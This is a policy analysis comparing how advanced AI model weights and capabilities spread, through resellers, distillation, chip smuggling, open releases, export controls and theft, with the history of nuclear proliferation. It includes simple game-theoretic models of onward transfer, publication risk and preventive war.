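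Resellers can charge so little partly because some of them also record their customers' conversations and sell the records to AI developers for distillation. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought such records and that MiniMax had secretly set up its own reselling service. Uren concludes that ordinary demand pays for the market and that the records are a by-product, so he expects the market to survive any restriction short of an outright ban.

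The same intermediary often serves several developers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba was using also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. These services work as hubs, but they are far easier to replace than Khan's partner in Dubai was. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a reseller whose customers included virologists with links to military institutions, but the operator was back within days.

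Resold access is the cheapest and least powerful thing a buyer can obtain. The model stays on its developer's computers, so the developer can still refuse requests and cut the buyer off. Fraudsters have used it. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used resold access to run more than 4,700 dating personas that it passed off as real people. The personas talked to at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026.

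Washington has been reluctant to punish the companies at the top of this market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The Reagan administration made a similar choice over Pakistan's nuclear program in the 1980s.

### Smuggled chips

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear equipment. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation (Kembery, 2024), summarizes the usual case for controlling them. Unlike data or algorithms, chips are physical, so governments can detect, count and withhold them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced kinds.

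The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have built a business on evading the restrictions. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

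This trade resembles Khan's early buying for Pakistan more than his later sales. The buyers want ordinary commercial goods from companies that mostly don't know where the goods will end up, and middlemen in third countries hide the destination. But investigators can look for the specially made parts a centrifuge plant needs, whereas a smuggled AI chip looks the same as one sold to a hospital.

Stopping chip smuggling would limit what a thief could do with a stolen model, but it would hardly prevent the thief from using it. The 13 chips in the earlier example are less than 0.01% of the 140,000 that may have reached China in a year. Large numbers of chips matter for training new models and running many copies of an existing one.

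The rules on what counts as smuggling also keep changing. On the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the chips involved to approved Chinese customers. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported new American restrictions on AI chips in November 2026.

### Open releases and exports to partners

Many developers give their models' weights away. DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to download in January 2025, and by late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. An open release is the closest AI counterpart to state nuclear assistance in what it hands over, because the recipient gets a working model to keep. The difference is that France could help Israel without helping Egypt, while a developer that publishes its weights helps everyone, including its own country's enemies.

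Kroenig's theory that states give nuclear help to those who share their enemies explains little about open releases. Developers give other reasons for releasing their models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company lost little by publishing and that doing so helped it attract talented people. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued the same year that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to its models, and that the company would benefit if other developers built on them. In July 2026, an open letter that Hiscott and Hendrycks discuss defended the importance of open-weight models.

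Open release can also spread abilities copied through distillation. If the American agencies are right, DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the outputs of American models and then published it, so anyone could download abilities that the American companies had tried to keep for paying customers. Khan passed stolen Dutch designs to three known buyers over about sixteen years, whereas any number of people can download a published model, usually without the publisher knowing who they are.

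The American government shares AI more selectively. In July 2025 Trump ordered a program to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to models and applications. The stated aim was to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology. This looks more like civil nuclear trade than sensitive assistance. The seller hopes to gain influence over the buyer, and keeps some of that influence if the models run on computers it controls.

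Washington cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that European lawmakers described Washington's power to do so as a "kill switch". A country with its own copy of an open-weight model does not face that risk, so tight control by one supplier makes a rival's open release more attractive. Gheorghe similarly found that nuclear buyers benefited from competition among sellers.

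### Export rules for model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule on chips that also covered the weights of advanced models. The weight controls applied to closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Exporters would need a license to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse the license, except for 18 foreign partners such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

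The rule exempted open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that it also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, even if they were above the threshold. This was practical because a license requirement cannot protect what anyone can download, but each strong open release would have shortened the list of controlled models. The rule also set security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad. These conditions were the part most relevant to theft, because license requirements do not stop thieves.

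The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it.

A year later, the same administration went further than the abandoned rule had. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other companies' models could do much the same.

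The order treated use of a model over the internet as an export of the model. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, because in 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS that power, which suggests some lawmakers thought BIS lacked it.

A Harvard Law Review essay argues that an employee who handles a model's weights probably receives controlled technology, but a customer who sees only its answers does not. The government could reply that customers can use those answers to train a copy of the model, a process called distillation. The essay counters that skilled engineers can already partly reconstruct ordinary software from the version sold to customers, yet the law does not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

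Critics attacked the policy as well as the law. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, found it absurd to favor selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from American models. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. But he pointed out that the 1990s attempt to restrict exports of encryption software had largely failed.

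On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls. In July the head of BIS told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

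This left no general license requirement for advanced weights in force, though the government could still impose one on individual companies by letter. Under a separate executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to show the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before release.

China has restricted some AI exports for longer. In August 2020 it revised its *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* to cover technologies including speech synthesis and personalized content recommendation. Companies need a license to export technology on the restricted list. The revision gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, whose Chinese owner was then under American pressure to sell the app's US business. The revision did not stop Chinese developers from publishing their models' weights.

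### Proposals borrowed from nuclear policy

Officials and researchers often compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons. CIA director John Ratcliffe did so on the day the June controls ended. Some proposals base specific rules on this comparison.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known proposal that draws on nuclear policy. It treats AI chips somewhat like fissile material. Governments would track the most powerful chips and keep them from terrorists and other dangerous buyers. Developers would guard their models' weights closely and build safeguards into the models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect rival states to deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects, which they compare with nuclear deterrence.

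The comparison with nuclear deterrence is looser. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone can see. A government that threatened sabotage would have to decide when a rival's AI research had become too dangerous. Similar judgments have been uncertain even for nuclear programs, as when American analysts had little confidence in their assessment of what Syria's reactor was for.

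The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, bases its proposals on nuclear safety rather than deterrence. It wants AI developers to meet security standards graded by risk and undergo audits, ideally under international rules like those for nuclear power stations. It also wants the riskiest models to be released in stages, or not openly at all. It argues for international rules because a model stolen by one state could later leak to the whole world.

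Both proposals depend on dangerous models needing a lot of hardware, and Kembery doubts this will last. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months (range 5.3 to 13 months). At that rate, the requirement falls about 140-fold in five years. Another projection he cites, which also accounts for cheaper hardware, has the cost of training a model of fixed ability falling 1,000-fold over the same period. A threshold such as 10^26 operations would then miss models as capable as those it was written to catch, unless regulators kept lowering it.

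Centrifuges have become easier to build since the 1960s, but a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material, so the IAEA can use the same threshold for decades. Kembery expects chip controls to remain useful for the largest AI models. He wants governments to also protect algorithms and other sensitive information, and to oversee computing outside the big data centers.

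## Modeling the onward spread of a stolen AI model

Someone who steals an AI model can keep it, sell it, share it with an ally or publish it. The harm from a theft depends on how often thieves pass models on, how far the copies spread, whether one of them becomes public, and how the victim's government responds. Political scientists have built formal models of some of these steps for nuclear weapons, and economists have begun to model AI races in a similar way.

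### War to stop a technology from spreading

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models two states that bargain over a fixed stake. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other can accept it, refuse it or go to war. The winner of a war takes the whole stake, but both sides bear the war's costs in every later round. After each peaceful round, a state has some chance of acquiring a new military technology. Good engineers and spies raise that chance. The other state's success may also raise it, because there is then something to copy or steal.

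Suppose A has the technology and B does not. B can offer A the whole stake for now, but B will demand a share once it has the technology too, and it cannot credibly promise otherwise. A attacks if war is worth more than even this best offer, which is when

*p*₁ − *c*₁ + *k*λ(*p*₁ − *p*₂) > 1 + *k*λ(*c*₁ + *c*₂)

Here *p*₁ is A's chance of winning a war now, and *p*₂ is its chance once both states have the technology. B's chance of getting the technology in a given round is λ. The costs of war to A and B, as shares of the stake, are *c*₁ and *c*₂. The factor *k* is δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the value a state puts on the next round compared with this one.

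For example, suppose that A would win 90% of the time now but only 50% once B has the technology, and that δ is 0.95. If war costs each side 5% of the stake per round, A attacks once B's chance of getting the technology exceeds about 2.6% a round. If war costs each side 15%, the threshold rises to about 13%. If it costs each side 20%, the total cost equals the shift in power, and A never attacks.

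In another version, B's chance of success rises over time, as it would for a nuclear program making progress. To put off the losses of war, A waits until B seems close to success, and B may succeed before A acts. Bas and Coe think this may help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the 1949 test came as a shock. Other scholars point to the losses such a war would have brought or to moral objections, and Bas and Coe concede that their model cannot settle the question.

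A nuclear program takes years, but a thief could get a full copy of an AI model in one operation, so the leading state would have less to watch and no late stage at which to strike. In Bas and Coe's game, the leading state, A, also has no reason to fight once B has the technology, because the shift in power has already happened. By that logic, A might start a war to prevent a theft but not in response to one. The game has only two states, however, so it can't represent B passing the technology to others.

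### Uncertainty about the other side

Bas and Coe assume that B is always trying to get the technology. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro let B choose whether to try, and A cannot be sure what B has chosen. If A could see B's choice, its threat of war would deter B. Because A cannot, B sometimes tries to get the technology, and A sometimes attacks on suspicion, even when B has no program. Debs and Monteiro later used the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 to illustrate the argument.

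Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add uncertainty about a nuclear program's progress as well as effort. In their model, chance affects when the program advances and when the other state finds out, and this timing can lead to a surprise bomb, a crisis or a war that may be mistaken. They also find that better monitoring, or measures that delay a nuclear program, may encourage proliferation.

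The uncertainty would probably be greater after the theft of an AI model. A government might not know who had the copy, or even that one existed. It could not find out by photographing a building, as Israel did in Syria.

William Spaniel shows in *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* that what a supplier learns about the recipient's scientists can also mislead the supplier. If the recipient is competent but looks incompetent, the supplier offers too little in return for restraint, and the recipient builds a bomb. A supplier of AI model weights would usually learn less than a nuclear supplier, because the recipient could run the model without foreign engineers on site. It would therefore get little information in exchange for giving up its leverage.

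### Theft in AI races

Economists usually model AI development as a race in which going faster means taking less care. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews several such models. In one, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms share the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to agree to slow down.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies make this kind of race more dangerous by increasing hostility and by shrinking the leader's lead, which leaves the leader less room to invest in safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing a full set of weights could also erase much of a leader's advantage.

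Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a more detailed account of how a follower catches up. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts six months behind, and its monthly progress is

own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term represents ideas that spread from the leader. At the start, it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. It shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months rather than six to catch a leader that had stopped. Many of the numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and others are Gan's assumptions.

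Unlike this gradual spread, a theft of weights would lift the follower to the leader's level in one step, and the second term would fall to zero. On Gan's starting values, the leader would then advance more than seven times as fast as the thief would through its own research, so the gap would soon reopen. The thief's supply of chips would largely determine how soon. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

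Gan mainly uses the model to study an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other has to respond. In the main example, cooperation can last until month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. A pause would also make theft more rewarding, because a stolen copy would stay at the frontier until the pause ended.

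### When a holder passes a copy on

The models above include only two parties, so they don't cover the transfer of a stolen copy to a third. The simple model below does. It is an original illustration, not a published result, and any number without a cited source is invented.

A holder is anyone with a working copy of the weights. It passes the copy on if

payment + harm to a shared rival > lost leverage + lost exclusivity + expected punishment + transfer cost

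Lost leverage is the influence the holder gives up over the recipient, including the ability to threaten it. Lost exclusivity is the advantage of having something few others have. Expected punishment is the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone discovers the transfer.

Kroenig's three conditions for nuclear assistance fit into this inequality. A supplier that cannot invade the recipient has little leverage to lose, one that shares an enemy with the recipient gains more from harming that enemy, and one that doesn't depend on a superpower expects less punishment. Kroenig gives payment little weight, but the fuel-cycle sales of the 1970s and Khan's business are reasons to include payment.

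| Term | Nuclear technology | Stolen AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | At least $100 million from Libya; about 12 billion Deutschmarks for West Germany's package for Brazil | Limited by what buyers can download for free |
| Harm to a shared rival | A bomb that restrains the rival, usually after years of work | Immediate use, for example in cyberattacks |
| Lost leverage | High for the Soviet Union in China, low for France in Israel | Avoidable if the holder sells access and keeps the weights |
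| Lost exclusivity | Low for Khan, whose laboratory was replacing its P-1 centrifuges | High at first, then falls as better models appear |
| Expected punishment | Light for Pakistan and North Korea | Probably lighter, with no machines to intercept |
| Transfer cost | About a million centrifuge parts for Libya's main order | Close to nothing for the file; chips and engineers for the recipient |

The ease of copying a model changes the result only when the two sides of the inequality are already close. A government that sees a great advantage in being the only thief will keep the weights even if sending them takes no effort. The Soviet Union, for example, had a finished sample bomb waiting in railcars for China and still did not send it.

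Tacit knowledge matters less for weights than for centrifuges, so the recipient can use its purchase sooner. It should therefore be willing to pay more, and the shared rival suffers sooner. The supplier also loses leverage faster. Libya would have needed Khan's partners for years to run its plant, whereas a buyer with a few competent engineers might not need the thief again after the first week, unless it wanted a better model.

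Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not profit by offering a stolen model to the public over the internet, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. It might still profit if the developer had never released the model. A thief that wants money but has few chips therefore has more reason to sell copies of the weights. Buyers would need their own chips, so they are more likely to be governments and companies than small criminal groups.

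Kroenig's distinction between strong and weak states is harder to apply to stolen AI models. France had little to fear from an Israeli bomb, which could not reach France without a missile or aircraft to carry it. An AI model can be used to attack computers anywhere, so distance protects the supplier less. A thief that gave a copy to a remote partner would have to consider whether the partner might one day use it against the thief.

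### How aging changes the decision

Centrifuge designs stay useful for a long time. Iran was still installing P-1 machines about thirty years after Khan stole the design. AI models lose their commercial value much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another.

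Falling prices reduce the value of both keeping a stolen model and buying it. Suppose a state that passes on a copy would receive a payment worth 2 and harm a rival it shares with the recipient, which is worth 3 to it. It would also lose leverage worth 2 and exclusivity worth 6, and face expected punishment equivalent to a loss of 1. The state would gain 5 and lose 9, so it keeps the model to itself.

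A year later, stronger models are on sale, and being one of the few holders is worth only 1. A partner that cannot buy the stronger models still wants the old one, so the payment is worth 1.5 and the harm to the rival 2. Leverage has fallen to 1, and the expected punishment is still 1. The state would now gain 3.5 and lose 3 by passing the copy on, so it does. A thief that keeps its copy to itself in the first months may therefore become a supplier later, much as Khan began selling the P-1 when his laboratory no longer needed it.

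The opportunity to sell a stolen model ends when anyone can download one as good. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If that continues, there may be only a few months when the holder of a stolen model with ordinary abilities is willing to sell it and someone else still wants to buy it. The period would be longer for a model with an unusual ability that open models lack, or for one so dangerous that its developer never released it.

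### When insiders decide

So far the holder has been a single actor, but the person who hands over a copy may not be the one who bears the consequences. An official or engineer with access to the weights would pass them on if

payment + personal satisfaction > expected personal punishment + effort

This inequality leaves out lost leverage and lost exclusivity because the state bears those losses. Khan's sales to Libya, for example, mattered far more to the sellers than to Pakistan's finances. The satisfaction could come from admiration, revenge or serving a cause. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of insiders who might release weights without payment because they believe everyone should have access to AI.

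A transfer happens if either inequality holds, so the overall risk is higher than either risk alone. If a state has a 5% chance of passing a copy on in a given year and its insiders have an independent 3% chance of doing so, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 8%. Threatening the state with sanctions would reduce the first risk but might do little about the second. To reduce the second, the state would have to guard its stolen copy well, which the victim might want it to do.

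The ease of copying a model helps an insider more than it helps a government. Khan needed suppliers, shipping agents, a laboratory and widespread official indifference to deliver an enrichment plant. Any of the people involved could have informed on him, and some did. Someone leaking a model file might need no accomplices. However, a state can restrict the file to a few computers and record who opens it, and Pakistan never had comparable control over Khan's stores.

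### How far a chain of transfers goes

The next step is to count copies. Let *r* be the average number of further holders that each holder creates. One thief then leads to *r* holders in the next round, *r*² in the round after that, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the average total, including the thief, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

The nuclear record gives a rough value for *r*, since there are no known AI thefts to count. Kroenig's table lists twelve recipients, two of which later made a total of six transfers. China supplied Pakistan, Iran and Algeria, and Pakistan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. That gives an *r* of 0.5. Two of the six transfers did not create a new holder, because Pakistan had already received help from France, and Iran was supplied twice. Counting only new holders lowers *r* to a third.

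| Basis | Recipients | Onward transfers | *r* | Average holders per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New holders only | 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| All onward transfers | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| All onward transfers, plus North Korea's reactor in Syria | 13 | 7 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| Assumed higher rate | – | – | 0.90 | 10 |

The Syrian reactor falls outside Kroenig's definition, but it shows that a recipient can become a supplier after a study's last year. Libya and North Korea received their first help in 1997, only three years before Kroenig's data end. The table may therefore understate *r*.

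Small errors in *r* matter more as *r* approaches 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the average chain from two holders to ten. At 1 or above, the average is infinite, although a chain can still end early if the first few holders don't pass the model on. With an *r* of 1.5, there would be about 21 holders on average after five rounds of transfers.

The nuclear record is also more uneven than the average suggests. China and Pakistan made all six transfers, three each, and the other ten recipients made none. If one holder in six passes the model to three others, as China and Pakistan each did, and the rest pass it to no one, *r* is still 0.5 and the average chain still has two holders. But the thief is the only holder in five cases out of six, and in the sixth the chain reaches seven holders on average. The kind of thief therefore matters most, and an analyst who knows the thief's identity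 should not use the average.

Most nuclear recipients could not have supplied anyone else. Algeria and Libya, for example, did not master what they received. But anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them perfectly on the first day. If all twelve nuclear recipients had supplied others as often as China and Pakistan did, *r* would have been 3. That is too pessimistic for AI, since Japan and Brazil mastered sensitive technology and did not supply the bomb to anyone. Still, it suggests that a value of *r* taken from the nuclear record is nearer the bottom of the plausible range for weights than the top.

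Easy copying also makes transfer chains harder to break. Stopping Pakistan cut off Libya because Libya still needed parts, but a recipient of model weights no longer needs its supplier once it has the file. Removing a hub would prevent that hub's future transfers but leave existing copies in place. The victim might not know where the hub was, because a file can change hands without the freight, bank transfers and foreign workshops that exposed Khan.

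Aging has the opposite effect because it limits the number of rounds, so the speed of transfers matters as much as their number. Nuclear technology was still valuable when China began supplying Pakistan, more than twenty years after Soviet help to China began. Suppose a stolen model, by contrast, is worth passing on for only one year, and *r* is 1.5. If each round takes six months, there is time for two rounds, and the average total is fewer than five holders. If each round takes one month, there is time for twelve, and the total is almost 390. A chain is unlikely to get that far, because later recipients would run out of partners without a copy.

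### The risk of public release

Any holder may also publish its copy, by choice or through carelessness. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the chance that the model becomes public within *t* years is

1 − 0.98^(*nt*)

| Holders | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% |
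| 10 | 18% | 45% |

A few private transfers can therefore turn a small risk of publication into a substantial one, even if every holder is as careful as the first. With 1,000 holders, the same 2% annual risk per holder would mean a 32% chance of publication within a week. The quick leak of Meta's LLaMA is less surprising given that so many researchers could apply for a copy.

Some holders will be less careful than others, and the least careful one can account for most of the risk. If four holders each have a 1% yearly chance of publishing the model and a fifth has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one publishes it within three years is 35%. With the fifth holder alone, it would be 27%. The risks are also not fully independent. One hacker might break into several holders that store their copies in similar ways, and a holder that learns of another transfer may see less reason to guard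 its own copy.

Publishing a stolen model's weights has no close nuclear equivalent. Someone with Khan's digital blueprints would still need a plant and fissile material, whereas someone with a published AI model needs only chips to run it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than a rival superpower stealing them. A rival government can be deterred, but terrorists are much more likely to use a biological weapon, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

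The three-year figures matter less if open models catch up quickly. If an open model of equal ability will exist within a year anyway, publishing the stolen one brings the danger forward by months, and the one-year column is the better guide. Delaying the danger by those months can still be valuable. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a contest over software vulnerabilities and finds that protection depends on a temporary gap in capability. Releasing a model publicly removes that gap and leaves attackers and defenders racing each other. The result depends on capability estimates from a panel of language models, because nobody can observe the values directly.

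Aging also does not make a published model harmless. Its price falls because better models exist, but its capabilities stay the same. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 could give the same help in 2030, on cheaper hardware, and would be just as dangerous unless vaccines, screening or other defenses had improved. The danger should fade faster for cyberattacks, because defenders can use newer models to fix the flaws that an older one would find.

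### Would onward spread justify a war?

A state whose AI model has been stolen might consider attacking the thief. Suppose the thief's own use of the model would cost the victim 10, and a war would cost it 12. War does not pay. Now suppose the thief might also pass the model to three other parties. Each has a 0.3 chance of receiving it and would cause a loss of 4. The expected loss becomes

10 + 3 × 0.3 × 4 = 13.6

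This is more than the cost of the war, so the prospect of onward spread appears to justify an attack that the theft alone did not. It also gives the victim a motive to attack after the theft. That motive is missing from Bas and Coe's game, where there is nothing left to prevent once the acquisition is complete.

But the victim gains only the part of the loss that the war averts, so the war is worthwhile only if that part exceeds 12/13.6, or about 88%. An attack on a nuclear plant can avert close to that share. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor before it had produced any plutonium, and lost little in doing so. An attack on a thief's data centers would destroy chips and slow the use of the model, but the thief could start again, or pass the model on, with a single copy kept on a hard drive elsewhere.

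| Response | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Loss averted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War that destroys every copy | 12 | 100% | 13.6 | +1.6 |
| War that destroys data centers only | 12 | 50% | 6.8 | −5.2 |
| Sabotage of data centers | 2 | 25% | 3.4 | +1.4 |

In this example, sabotage is worthwhile but a realistic war is not. Bas and Coe make the related point that limited attacks may be less destructive than a war but might have to be repeated. Repeating sabotage could be difficult, since a thief that expected more of it would spread its copies around.

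War could increase onward spread. A government under attack has little exclusivity left to protect and less to fear from further punishment, which makes the inequality for passing on a copy easier to satisfy. If the attack raised the chance that each of the three others would receive the model from 0.3 to 0.6, it would add 3.6 to the victim's expected loss. Unlike a centrifuge buyer, the thief could also threaten in advance to publish the weights if attacked.

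Poor detection weakens the case for war further. If the victim is only 80% sure that it has identified the thief, the expected loss it could prevent falls from 13.6 to about 10.9, even if the attack destroys every copy. That is less than the loss the war would cause. The victim also risks attacking a country that stole nothing, the kind of mistake that Debs and Monteiro describe.

The danger of war may be greater before a theft than after it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think a preventive war over AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks is unlikely. But they think a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. In Bas and Coe's inequality, a state with a monopoly has more reason to attack when it thinks a theft is more likely.

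*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a danger in preventing theft from an American project to build superintelligence. Rivals may use force to stop the project if they cannot keep pace by stealing its results. Better security would then reduce the risk of onward spread but increase the risk of war, at least if the rivals believed that the project was close to success and that they had no other way to catch up.

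Perfect security is unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and *Superintelligence Strategy* considers it implausible to make weights safe from a superpower. It proposes guarding them well enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Under the assumptions used here, the most likely thief would then be a state, which would lose more than those groups by giving up exclusive access when it passed the model on, and would have more to fear from publishing it.
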